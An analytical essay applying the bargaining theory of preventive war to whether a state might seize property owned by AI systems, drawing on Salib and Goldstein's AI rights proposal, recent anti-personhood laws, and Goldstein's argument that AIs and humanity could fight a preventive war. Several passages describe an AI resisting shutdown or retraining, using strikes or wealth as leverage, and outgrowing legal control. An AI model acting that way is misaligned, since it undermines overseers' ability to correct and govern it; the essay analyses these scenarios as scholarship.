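# Preventive expropriation of AI-held property when AI economic power is rising

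## AI-held property and the reasons a state might seize it

Preventive expropriation is when a state seizes property to stop its owner from becoming too strong to bargain with later. Its military counterpart is preventive war, in which a country attacks a rising rival before the rival can catch up. The idea applies to AI because some scholars now propose giving AI systems the legal right to own property, and an AI that owns property may grow stronger than the state that protects its property rights.

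Suppose an AI system lawfully owns a company that schedules freight for small manufacturers. The company started with a handful of clients, has roughly doubled its revenue every year, and has never broken a contract or a law. Officials in the finance ministry have no complaint about its conduct, but they worry that in ten years the AI might own ports and data centres and be so capable that no court or police force could make it give anything up. One official therefore proposes taking the company now, while a court order would still be enough, arguing that nobody will be able to hold the AI to any promise it makes today.

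Parts of this case already exist. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 to test how much of a retail business an AI could manage. The shop is run by Luna, an AI agent, which is a system that acts on its own instead of only answering questions. Luna decides on stock and prices, hires staff and posts monthly updates to the shop's blog, but has no legal capacity to own the shop.

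### The proposal to give AIs private law rights

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), an article by a law professor and a philosopher in the June 2026 *Virginia Law Review*, proposes giving AIs the private law rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. It excludes political rights, which Salib and Goldstein think do little to reduce the risk of conflict.

They have in mind artificial general intelligences, systems that can replace human labour across much of the economy and carry out long plans. Their argument covers an AI that has goals in conflict with human goals, can reason strategically and has at least moderate power to act in the world. They want the rights for the sake of human safety, so their case doesn't depend on whether the AI is conscious.

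Salib and Goldstein argue that letting AIs own property would make people safer. They start from current law, under which an AI belongs to the company that made it. Suppose the AI's goals overlap with the company's by forty percent, and a replacement's would overlap by eighty. The company does better by switching the AI off or retraining it. An AI that can plan will foresee this and has reason to resist. The company can foresee the resistance, which gives it reason to act sooner. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Threatening the AI with punishment does little to deter it, since it already expects to be switched off or retrained.

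Trade is supposed to help humans and AIs avoid conflict through many small contracts. People might, for example, supply computing power in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. Each exchange leaves both sides better off, and Salib and Goldstein expect a long run of them to be worth far more than either side could gain by attacking. A single contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue.

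The other two rights, to own property and to sue for harm, support the contracts. An AI that could not keep what it earned would have no reason to trade. *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024), an earlier summary, explains that without a right to sue for harm, people could use threats to turn every bargain into a concession. Owning property also gives an AI something to lose, so legislatures could forbid AIs to buy weapons or improve their own design, and enforce the ban with fines.

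Salib and Goldstein rejected a simpler right for AIs, the right not to be switched off, partly because humans could not credibly promise to go on honouring it as AIs became more capable. This poses a problem for their argument, because a property right is also a promise, and the finance official proposes to break it for the same reason. They answer that a right not to be switched off helps one side at the other's expense, while property and contract rights let both sides gain. That difference is real, but whether it is enough to make the promise credible depends on how the gains from trade compare with what the state could lose by waiting.

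Hoel and Aguirre argue in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that granting AIs almost any right starts a slide towards human disempowerment. Salib and Goldstein take the worry seriously but think this outcome is less likely than it first appears. Hoel and Aguirre present their argument as a reason never to grant the rights, but it would equally be a reason to revoke them. A government persuaded by it after AIs had acquired property would have a motive to take that property back.

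### The legal position in late 2026

For now AI systems are property and own nothing. US law does not recognise them as legal persons, which can hold rights and duties of their own. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) notes that courts have not settled whether an AI is a product, a service or something else. The recent state laws against AI personhood therefore take no existing rights away from AIs. They mainly constrain judges, who might otherwise have extended personhood to AIs through case law.

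Four states have such laws: Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026). Idaho's bill also covered animals, environmental entities and inanimate objects, and public debate over it was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law in court, and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) listed the case as pending in June.

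Tennessee's law is the newest, and accounts of its wording differ. AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports that the bill passed the Senate by 26 to 6 and the House by 93 to 2 in early April, and that it excludes AI from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". A later entry, AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026), reports that the governor signed the bill and describes it as excluding AI from legal personhood in general. Corporations own property without being natural persons, so only the broader exclusion would clearly rule out the corporate-style status that Salib and Goldstein want for AIs.

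Legislators elsewhere have tried to follow. AI Frontiers counted bills in twelve states since 2022. Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it stalled in the Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* resembles Ohio's bill, while its *HB 2286* lists AI with bodies of water, weather and astronomical objects. According to AI Frontiers, the newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin go beyond a general ban on personhood and specifically bar AIs from owning property. South Carolina and Washington also had bills pending in June. In September, Kentucky representative Adrielle Camuel proposed a bill to confirm that AI is not a person (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure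 AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

Delaware is moving the other way, though not as far as some coverage suggests. Its Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, head of the company Norm Ai, argued in Fortune (2026) that the state should give autonomous systems a legal identity so that people harmed by them have a definite entity to bring claims against. The draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would create an "artificial intelligence company" that has an AI agent as its manager and can sue and be sued in its own name.

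Each company would have a single owner, called its member, which could be a living human or an ordinary Delaware business entity but not another AI company. The member would be entitled to the profits, could alter the agent's abilities and training, and could dissolve the company at will and keep whatever remained after its debts were paid. Hoel and Aguirre write that the scheme would in practice give the agent the rights of a corporation. That fairly describes the agent's day-to-day control, but the agent would own nothing.

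The scheme is not law either. Quinn reported on 19 November 2026 that nobody had yet introduced the bill. Three weeks earlier, James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, had written to Delaware's governor to ask for documents. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on such state initiatives, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

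### Four motives for seizure

Expropriation here means that a state takes property without full compensation. A highway agency that buys a field at its market price does not expropriate the farmer in this sense. A state that wants to keep an AI owner weak has to underpay, because if it took the AI's freight company and paid what the company was worth, the AI would be as rich as before and could buy or build another.

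States take property for several reasons, and the freight company can illustrate four of them.

In *predation*, a government short of money seizes a profitable AI-owned company for its revenue. Officials would want the company just as much if they knew the AI would never grow stronger, but they would lose interest if the company's accounts were empty.

A state might seize an AI's property as punishment, as when a court confiscates an AI's company because the AI bribed customs officers. Salib and Goldstein rely on this possibility, because the threat of losing assets makes fines effective against an AI that has them. Delaware's draft would similarly let the Attorney General ask a court to dissolve an AI company whose activities are unlawful.

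A seizure is pre-emptive when there is evidence that an attack is imminent but nobody has suffered harm yet. For example, investigators discover that an AI is about to use a company's network to shut down a port, and the government takes control of the company's servers that night.

*Prevention.* In the opening case, the state acts only on a forecast, with no wrong committed and no sign of an attack. The clearest parallels are military. In May 1954 a study group of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed that President Eisenhower consider deliberately bringing on a war with the Soviet Union before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a serious threat. The group's reasoning relied on what the Soviet Union would later be able to do and did not require a Soviet attack to be under way. By that autumn Eisenhower had approved a policy paper that rejected preventive war.

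Innocent owners can lose property to both predation and prevention. A predatory government wants the assets and does not care who holds them, while a government acting preventively targets a particular owner for conduct that has not happened and may never happen. In punishment and pre-emption, the government also targets a particular owner, but for something the owner has already done or begun to do.

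An AI can avoid punishment by obeying the law, and it can avoid a pre-emptive seizure by not preparing attacks. It may be able to hold off a predatory government by handing over a steady share of its revenue, if the government prefers a regular income to a one-time gain. None of these steps removes a preventive motive, because the freight company's lawful success is what alarms the ministry, and another good year makes the alarm worse. A promise of future restraint would help only if something could hold the AI to it later. Theorists of war call the lack of any such mechanism a commitment problem.

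Governments rarely have just one motive, and the reason they give for a seizure may not be the main one. A ministry that wants the revenue can cite future dangers, or it can look for a regulatory offence when it actually fears what the AI might become. As a rough test, the motive was preventive if a reliable guarantee that the AI would never become much stronger would have led the government to drop the seizure.

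### AI-held property and human-owned AI companies

AI-held property means assets that the law would treat as belonging to the AI system itself. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fall outside this definition because humans and human institutions own them. Delaware's AI companies would also fall outside it. If the state took one, the loss would fall on the member that owns it, no matter how much of the business the AI agent ran.

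A government might also nationalise an AI developer preventively, fearing that the firm's shareholders and executives would one day be too powerful to govern. But it would be dealing with people, who can vote, lobby and sue, and whom it could buy out. The takeover would also normally give the government control of the AI systems, since they are among the firm's assets.

Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, an AI owner would have no political rights, so its protection against expropriation would rest on the courts and on the government's interest in continued trade. Seizing its property might not remove the danger. Unless the state also took the computers the AI ran on, the AI would keep its abilities and have good evidence that lawful trade had not protected it. The proposal also depends on AIs expecting to keep what they earn, and a single preventive seizure would give every other AI owner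 a reason to doubt that.

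## Why a shift in power can make rational parties fight

The reasoning behind preventive seizure comes from political scientists who study wars between states. It starts from a puzzle that Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995): wars keep happening even though they destroy things that both sides value. Two governments that foresee the damage could agree in advance on something close to the settlement that fighting would produce, and share what they saved. To explain a war, one therefore has to show why the two governments could not find, or could not keep, a deal that both preferred, as well as why a government expected to gain from fighting.

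### The bargaining range

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. The first state's chance of winning a war over it, p, is 0.5, and so is the second's. Fighting would destroy a fraction d = 0.2 of the territory's value. The winner would take the remaining 80, so war is worth 0.5 × 80 = 40 to each state on average. Both do better under any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40. These splits, in which the first state gets more than 40 and less than 60, form the bargaining range.

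In general, the first state's share runs from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d, so the range is as wide as d, the fraction that war would destroy. The odds of victory only move this range up or down. If the first state would win four times out of five, its share lies between 64 and 84. The opponent gets a small share, but fighting would give it only 16 on average. In this model, an unequal balance of power is therefore no reason for war as long as the balance does not change.

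Fearon's argument assumes that the parties can divide what they are fighting over and that their leaders do not enjoy gambling. Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the conclusion holds without either assumption. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which could not be divided. But the two sides in such a dispute could draw lots with the same odds that war offers and avoid the losses of war. On Powell's analysis, the obstacle to settling the dispute this way is that nobody can make the loser of the draw respect the result.

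Governments can also fail to settle within the bargaining range because they disagree about where it lies. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not easily correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe a boast and a full explanation would have revealed the war plan.

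Powell accepts that missing information explains a good deal, but he thinks it fits some wars badly. In the standard models of this kind, a government that knows exactly what its opponent will settle for always prefers conceding that much to fighting. But in 1939 Britain became surer of what Hitler wanted and less willing to grant it. Fearon's later work on civil wars raises a similar difficulty, since after a few years of fighting both sides usually know each other's strength and still keep fighting. Fearon and Powell explain such cases by the commitment problem, in which both parties know the range of acceptable deals but no deal within it would last.

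### Fearon's condition for preventive war

Fearon shows how this happens with two states that bargain repeatedly over the same benefits. In each period the rising party demands a share, and the declining party either accepts the demand or goes to war. Whoever wins a war keeps all the benefits from then on. The rising party would win with probability p₁ in the first period and with a higher probability, p₂, in every later one. War reduces the declining party's payoff by a fixed amount, c. A payoff in the next period is worth a fraction δ of the same payoff today, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. Benefits of 1 in every period forever are worth 1/(1 − δ) in total.

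By fighting in the second period, the declining party could expect (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c. The rising party knows this and demands as much as it can without provoking a war, which leaves the declining party with a share of 1 − p₂ − c(1 − δ) in every period from then on.

In the first period, the most that the rising party can do is give up the whole of that period's benefits. If the declining party accepts, it gets at best

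1 + δ[1 − p₂ − c(1 − δ)]/(1 − δ).

If it fights at once, it gets

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c.

Multiplying both expressions by (1 − δ) and cancelling terms shows that fighting at once is better whenever

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

The left side is roughly the power that the declining party is about to lose, and the right side is its cost of war, heavily scaled down. With δ at 0.95, all future benefits together are worth 20. A war that cost the declining party 4 would use up a fifth of that, but would count for only 4 × 0.0025 = 0.01 on the right side. A rise in the other party's chance of winning from 20 to 23 percent would be enough to cause a war.

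In this model, the declining party fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept once the rising party is stronger. It does not fear an invasion, because the rising party only makes demands. Fearon's illustration is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would still not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to have great leverage over the US economy, which depended on oil imports.

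War can occur even when the parties agree on who is stronger and by how much, and each understands that the other would rather avoid the costs of war. Good intentions on the rising party's part would not solve the problem, because its new position gives it an incentive to ask for more. Fearon notes that the declining party also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting in the second period rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position would not weaken, and it would not need to fight in the first.

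Fearon finds the same motive in Berlin in 1914. German leaders expected Russia to grow stronger and then press harder in the Balkans, which could break up Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in return for being left alone, but the promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. A stronger Russia would have found Austria giving way and kept pushing. Fearon does not claim that this motive alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would let Austria have its way against Serbia, and the preventive motive mainly made them more willing to risk being wrong.

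### Powell's general condition

Powell's version of the argument covers much more than wars between states. In his model, two parties divide a stream of benefits worth 1 in each period. Either can use force to secure an expected share of the stream for good, called its lock-in payoff. Force destroys part of the stream, the lock-in payoffs change over time, and neither party can bind itself to future divisions. States cannot bind themselves because there is no authority above them. Powell also mentions the absence of the rule of law and the inability of one Congress to bind the next as obstacles to commitment. He finds the same structure in models of coups, civil wars and the ways governments shield a policy from their successors.

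Let T be the value of the whole stream, 1/(1 − δ). Let R₁ be what the rising party can lock in now, R₂ what it will be able to lock in next period, and Q₁ what the declining party can lock in now. To prevent a war, the rising party must offer the declining party at least Q₁. It can hand over all of the current period's benefits, which are worth 1. From next period on, it can credibly promise only what is left after it has received R₂, since it could always get R₂ by force. Bargaining must therefore fail if

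Q₁ > 1 + δ(T − R₂).

Because 1 + δT equals T, the inequality can be rearranged, with R₁ subtracted from both sides, to give

δR₂ − R₁ > T − (R₁ + Q₁).

The left side measures how much the rising party's lock-in payoff grows in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the stream after each party has received as much as it could take by force. War follows when this growth exceeds the surplus. Since the comparison covers a single period, the speed of a shift matters as well as its size.

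The condition becomes simpler for a war that destroys a fraction d of the stream. The two parties can then lock in (1 − d)T between them, so the surplus is dT. If the rising party's chance of winning goes from p to p + Δ, substituting and dividing by T gives

(1 − d)[δ(p + Δ) − p] > d.

For very patient parties, with δ close to 1, this reduces to

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war destroys a fifth of the value, the rising party's chance of winning has to jump by more than 0.25, and if war destroys a third, by more than 0.5. If war destroys half or more, no jump is large enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than 1.

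### A worked example

If δ = 0.95, the whole stream is worth 20. If war destroys a fifth of it and the rising party starts with a 0.2 chance of winning, the declining party can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 20 = 12.8 from fighting now.

Suppose first that the rising party's chance will go up to 0.6. From next period it could secure 0.6 × 0.8 × 20 = 9.6, which leaves at most 10.4 for the declining party. Accommodation is worth no more than 1 + 0.95 × 10.4 = 10.88 to the declining party today. That is less than the 12.8 it expects from fighting now, so it fights.

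The rising party gets only 3.2 from this war, and the two parties together lose 4. Both would do better with a deal worth 13 to the declining party and 7 to the rising party. But even if the rising party took nothing in the first period, its 7 would be worth only about 7.4 by the second, when it could get 9.6 by force. It would therefore break the deal, and the declining party knows this in advance.

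If the rising party's chance of winning increases only to 0.4, it will be able to secure 6.4. Accommodation can then be worth up to 1 + 0.95 × 13.6 = 13.92 to the declining party, more than the 12.8 it would get by fighting now, so peace can hold. A more destructive war can also make peace possible. If the chance rises to 0.6 but war destroys two fifths of the stream, fighting now is worth only 9.6 to the declining party, while accommodation can be worth up to 13.16.

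These figures assume that the declining party keeps the whole bargaining surplus in later periods, as it does in Powell's version of the model, where the declining party makes the offers. In Fearon's version the rising party makes the demands and takes the surplus. The difference is large:

| Rising party's later chance of winning | Cost of conflict (d) | Value of fighting now | Value of accommodation if the declining party keeps the surplus | Value of accommodation if the rising party takes it |
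|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 12.8 | 10.88 | 7.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 12.8 | 13.92 | 10.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 9.6 | 13.16 | 5.56 |

If the rising party takes the surplus, the declining party does better by fighting in all three cases. Powell's condition therefore marks the point beyond which no credible offer can prevent war, however the parties bargain. Below that point, peace is possible but depends on how much of the surplus the rising party will leave the declining party. Powell describes bargaining power as a cushion against adverse shifts.

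This is one reason Fearon's condition is so much easier to meet. The other is that the cost of war is fixed. Powell points out, in discussing a related model of Fearon's, that a one-off cost becomes trivial relative to a long stream of benefits when the parties are patient. If war instead destroys a fraction of all future benefits, the loss does not become trivial, however patient they are.

### First strikes and other sources of war

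Fearon treats pre-emptive war as a separate commitment problem. He compares it to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep it. Repeated dealings do not help, because the one who is betrayed may not survive to the next round.

Powell argues that the gunslingers' problem is also a shift in power. Suppose a state wins with probability p + f if it attacks and p − f if its opponent attacks first. It needs a share of at least (p + f)(1 − d) to refrain from attacking, and its opponent needs (1 − p + f)(1 − d). The two shares add up to more than the whole, and no peaceful division can satisfy both states, when

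2f(1 − d) > d.

This condition is the same as the one for patient parties, with 2f in place of Δ. A state that keeps negotiating lets its opponent strike first, which lowers its own chance of winning from p + f to p − f. For example, suppose war destroys a fifth of the value and two equal states each win 65 percent of the time when they attack first. Each then needs at least 52 percent of the value to hold back, and they can't both get that much. If striking first gives each only a 60 percent chance of winning, each needs only 48 percent, so a deal is possible.

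Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in 1914 strongly believed in attacking first, but they had held that belief for years, with the same weapons, and had stayed at peace. He thinks such advantages more often narrow the range of workable deals and make other quarrels harder to settle.

A concession can shift power too. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for some small islands, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns cared less about the islands than about what Stalin might demand once he had them, and their refusal led to the Winter War. Fearon later showed that two states in this position can avoid war through a series of small concessions if each one changes the military odds only slightly. Bargaining can break down when the next concession is something like a mountain pass, which changes the odds all at once.

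Powell also describes a route to war that requires no shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely, but only by spending heavily on arms in every period. If that burden exceeds the cost of fighting, it may prefer to fight now and spend less afterwards. In 1953, the year before his administration rejected preventive war, Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of permanent deterrence might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

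In most of these models, the rising party does not choose whether to grow. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, Debs and Monteiro instead model growth that comes from the rising party's own investment, such as a weapons programme. If rivals can see the investment, the rising party expects that investing would provoke an attack, so it does not invest and peace holds. War becomes possible when it could invest in secret, because rivals may attack on suspicion. The more effective such attacks are, the more likely they are to hit a state that was not arming. On this account, preventive war requires imperfect information as well as a commitment problem.

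### Do expected power shifts lead to war?

Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. He also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who thinks preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war by themselves.

The theory is hard to test statistically because it concerns how leaders expect the balance of power to change, while most data record only what the balance was. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson built a model to forecast each state's future power and used the forecasts in place of leaders' expectations. They found that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war rises, the other state in the pair becomes more likely to start a war against it, as Fearon and Powell predict. This result depends on the assumption that leaders at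 the time foresaw roughly what the model forecasts, and it does not show that the leaders who attacked did so for preventive reasons.

A later article, *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), adds uncertainty about whether the shift will happen. In its model, an unlikely but extreme shift is more dangerous than a likely but moderate one. The model also implies that war becomes more likely when governments pay higher interest on their debt, and data on pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1992 support this second result.

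Other work suggests that large shifts often do not occur, or pass without war. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, observe that economic shifts large and rapid enough to trigger preventive war are exceedingly rare. If so, economic growth alone will seldom satisfy Powell's condition among states. Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous*, compared twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945 and argued that the outcome depended on the declining state's military strategy. War was likely if that state planned a fast war of manoeuvre, but the shift passed peacefully if it expected to have to wear its opponent down. This fits the bargaining model, since a state that expects a quick victory also expects a low cost of conflict, but twelve cases are too few to rule out many other explanations.

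Laboratory experiments avoid guessing what leaders expected, because the experimenter sets the odds and tells the players. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had students in Nanjing play a two-stage version of the game for money. In each stage the rising player offered the declining player part of a pot of 10 tokens, and the declining player accepted or fought. A fight cost each player 5 tokens, ended the game and gave the winner all 20. The declining player's chance of winning was 80 percent in the first stage and 30 percent in the second.

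Fighting in the first stage was therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average to the declining player. The rising player could offer at most 10 in that stage and had no reason to offer anything later, so the theory predicts a fight every time. In a second version, the declining player's initial chance of winning was 70 percent. Fighting was worth 9 tokens on average, which the rising player could match, so the theory predicts no fights.

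Declining players started a fight in the first stage in 56.6 percent of games with the larger shift and 41.0 percent with the smaller one. The difference is in the predicted direction but far smaller than the theory implies. When the rising player offered all 10 tokens, the gap was wider, with fights in 46.8 percent of games against 25.1 percent. Rising players behaved much as predicted. With the larger shift, they offered the full pot in the first stage of more than half the games, and in the second stage, when they were the stronger side, they offered less than half a token on average.

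In a third version, Abbink and colleagues kept the larger shift but made the rising player's promise for the second stage binding. Fights fell to 44.3 percent, while the theory predicts none. Rising players often promised too little, which explains part of the gap. But when they committed at least 11 tokens in total, which should have been enough, declining players still fought in 31.8 percent of games. Some people evidently fight even when a credible deal would leave them no worse off on average.

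Abbink and colleagues also varied the cost of a fight. When a fight cost each player 9 tokens, preventive wars nearly disappeared if the rising player offered as much as possible in the first stage, and when it cost each player 1 token, they became more common. Wars were rarer when the players could exchange messages before each round, and when the same two players stayed together for the whole session, although the theory predicts a fight in both cases.

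## The argument for preventive expropriation, premise by premise

When the reasoning behind preventive war is applied to AI-held property, it gives an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI-held wealth will grow relative to the state's own resources.
2. That wealth will become bargaining power against the state.
3. Once AIs are stronger than the state, nobody will be able to hold them to promises they made when they were weaker.
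4. Seizing AI-held property now secures more for the state than the best promise an AI can credibly make.
5. Therefore the state seizes the property.

The core of the argument comes from the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) that AIs and humanity could end up in a preventive war. He applies Fearon's reasoning about states, with humanity as the declining party. Humanity can foresee that stronger AIs will demand a larger share, so it cannot trust a bargain made today. Goldstein expects this shift in power because AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities abruptly, and may come to improve themselves.

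The premise about broken promises comes from Goldstein, and so does the comparison between acting now and accepting a promise, although in Goldstein's version acting now means war rather than seizure. The two premises about wealth are an extension. In Goldstein's account, the AIs become more likely to win a war because their abilities grow, and property comes up only as a possible remedy. The idea that a state could prevent this shift by taking assets is also an extension, and a risky one, since an AI can become more capable without becoming richer.

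Goldstein also limits the argument to AIs roughly as powerful as humans. Much weaker systems pose little threat, and vastly stronger ones would have no need to bargain with humans.

### Wealth, influence and force

The freight company's revenue doubles every year, but the treasury's revenue rises with it as long as the company pays tax. Suppose the state takes 30 percent of all income. If AI owners earn 1 percent of national income, they keep $0.70 for every $30 the state collects. If they earn nearly all of it, they keep almost $70 for every $30. Their after-tax income can grow about a hundredfold relative to the state's, but at that tax rate it can never be more than about 2.3 times as large.

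AI wealth could exceed this limit, because AIs might save for decades while governments spend what they collect. The limit also disappears if the state can no longer collect the tax. But in that case the AIs have already escaped the law, and their wealth is as much a result of their power as a cause of it.

Wealth gives its owner leverage in a conflict, though it isn't enough to win one by itself. An AI that carried half a country's freight could threaten to stop, and Goldstein expects strikes by AI workers to be among the first things AIs might do together. Fearon's example of Iraq and Saudi oil concerned this kind of leverage. But a government that can still send in the police can also requisition the lorries, so the AI can threaten no more than the disruption before the government takes them over.

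Money can also buy political influence. A state could prevent the most direct kind by forbidding AIs to fund campaigns or lobby, without taking any of their property. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign corporations operating abroad have no free speech rights under US law, although American courts enforce their contracts. Indirect influence is harder to prevent. If the freight company employs ten thousand people, many of them will vote for whoever promises to leave their employer alone.

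Only force changes the odds of a fight directly. An AI could turn wealth into force if it were free to buy weapons, or to buy computing power and use it to become more capable. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, because if people expected AIs to become dramatically stronger, AIs might no longer believe people's promises to respect their other rights. This reasoning comes close to accepting the logic of preventive expropriation, even though that logic threatens Salib and Goldstein's own proposal more than any other.

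The kind of asset therefore matters more than its price. Goldstein describes disputes in which any settlement would itself shift power, as when two countries quarrel over high ground that gives its holder a military advantage. For AI, Goldstein's examples are a right to self-improvement and an off-switch. The closest equivalent in property law would be a large data centre that an AI could use for its own development. So even if all the premises hold, a ministry worried about force has a much stronger reason to take that data centre than to take a freight company with a fleet of lorries.

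The AI's abilities may also improve because human engineers keep improving the system it runs on, or because other developers build better ones, and confiscating its savings would not prevent either.

### Why courts might not be enough

Governments do not usually expropriate owners as a precaution just because they are getting richer. A government has no need to seize a young supermarket chain for fear of what it will become in twenty years, because it will still be able to tax the chain, fine it or break it up. Nobody has to rely on the owners' promise to obey the law. The states in Fearon's and Powell's models have no authority above them to enforce their promises, which is why those promises fail.

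The AI case involves two promises, which fail for different reasons. The AI promises to keep obeying the law once it is strong, and the state promises to leave the AI's property alone while the AI is weak. The finance official wants to seize the property because the AI's promise is in doubt, and is able to because the state's promise is not firm enough to prevent it. A judge could block the seizure by ruling it unlawful, but the official would still worry about whether the AI will obey the law once it is strong.

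Salib and Goldstein argue that law can constrain how humans treat AIs, because companies, police and judges act within a working legal order, and a judge is unlikely to ignore written law. They therefore reject, for relations between humans and AIs, the view common among realists in international relations that law has little effect of its own on what powerful parties do. Their argument is a good reason to expect courts to stop an official who tries to seize AI property alone. It is a weaker reason to expect courts to stop a legislature, which can rewrite the law, and AIs without political rights could not vote against the change.

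Salib and Goldstein concede that a future government might tax AIs so heavily that their property rights would mean very little. They reply that foreign corporations and non-citizens face the same risk, yet few governments tax them that heavily, because doing so would lose the benefits of dealing with them. The comparison helps less against preventive expropriation than against expropriation for gain, since hardly anyone expects immigrants or foreign firms to outgrow the state.

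There is no fixed level of wealth above which courts lose control of an owner. Courts rely on banks to freeze accounts, registrars to transfer titles, and officers to enter buildings. They can still enforce an order against an AI worth a trillion dollars if the people around it comply, but they might be unable to enforce one against a much poorer AI if hospitals would close without it and no minister dared to act. Unlike human owners, an AI may also have no body for the police to arrest, and it may never die and leave its estate to heirs.

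The state may not be the only enforcer. *The case for AI property rights*, an essay that defends such rights as a way to prevent an AI revolt, describes secure property as a focal point, a rule that people follow because they expect everyone else to. The essay argues that the other 49 American states could strip Alaskans of roughly a trillion dollars in wealth, but refrain mainly because nobody's property would feel safe afterwards. Similarly, AIs that robbed humans would have to wonder which of them would be robbed next, so a strong AI might keep its promises to a weak state because other AIs were watching.

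The essay allows that this protection would fail if one AI outstripped all the others, if AIs could coordinate so well that they no longer needed property rules, or if they settled on a rule that protected only AIs. Preventive expropriation makes the AI-only rule more likely, because a state that takes property from AIs for being AIs is already treating AI and human owners differently.

Even if the courts will one day lose their power over AIs, it doesn't follow that the state should expropriate now. If officials knew this would happen in 2040, they would do best to collect taxes and enjoy cheap freight until 2039, then decide whether to expropriate. The same is true in Powell's model when power jumps at a known date, since fighting earlier only makes the destruction happen sooner.

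An early seizure can be explained only if officials do not know the date. Goldstein gives several reasons why they might not: nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into the odds of winning a conflict, there is no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from, and the systems are hard to interpret. Uncertainty can also leave officials with no preventive motive. Goldstein expects some people to keep thinking of AIs as docile and to put the human chance of victory at 1. Officials who thought so would see no shift in power, although they might still seize the company for its revenue, expecting no resistance.

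### Would a seizure settle anything?

If the state seizes an AI's property because it fears what the AI will become, the seizure has to change that outcome. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise a similar objection to the standard account of preventive war, arguing that an explanation of why a war starts must also explain how it ends. If a commitment problem caused the war, fighting must have removed the problem before the two sides could make peace. If they could make peace with the problem still in place, the problem cannot have caused the war.

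Destroying one side would remove it, but most wars end before that. Of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 67 that ended short of total military victory. Their explanation is that fighting uses up the resources that made an attack tempting.

In the numerical example, two equal sides hold 30 units each and dispute a prize worth 12. Each battle destroys 1 unit of each side's holdings and has an 18 percent chance of making one side collapse. At first there is so much to win that neither side can deter a surprise attack. If neither collapses, they make peace after twelve battles, because what is left is no longer worth the risk. By then they have destroyed 24 units in a dispute over 12. Each ends up with 24, although either could have given up the whole prize at the start and kept 30.

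The power shift in this model comes from the advantage of surprise, while the finance ministry is worried about a shift that comes from long-run growth, so the result does not carry over directly. But the result rests on a requirement that applies in both cases. Unless fighting destroys one side, it solves a commitment problem only if it makes the power shift smaller. Taking an AI's assets may make the shift smaller only for a while.

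The freight company doubles in size every year. If the state takes seven eighths of it, the AI recovers the loss in three years. If the state takes 99 percent, the AI recovers in less than seven years. Taking everything would delay the AI for longer, but it built the company from a handful of clients once and would know more the second time. The state could forbid anyone to deal with the AI again, but somebody would have to enforce that ban for as long as the AI existed.

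This matters for the earlier worked example, in which the whole stream of benefits was worth 20, conflict destroyed a fifth of it, and the state had a 0.8 chance of winning now but only a 0.4 chance later. Fighting at once was worth 12.8 to the state, and the best credible deal was worth 10.88. The figure of 12.8 treats victory as permanent. Suppose instead that each period is a year, that the AI recovers after n years, and that it then reaches the strong position it would have reached anyway. The most the state can get from then on is a stream worth 10.4, so seizure is worth

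0.8 × [16(1 − δⁿ) + 10.4δⁿ].

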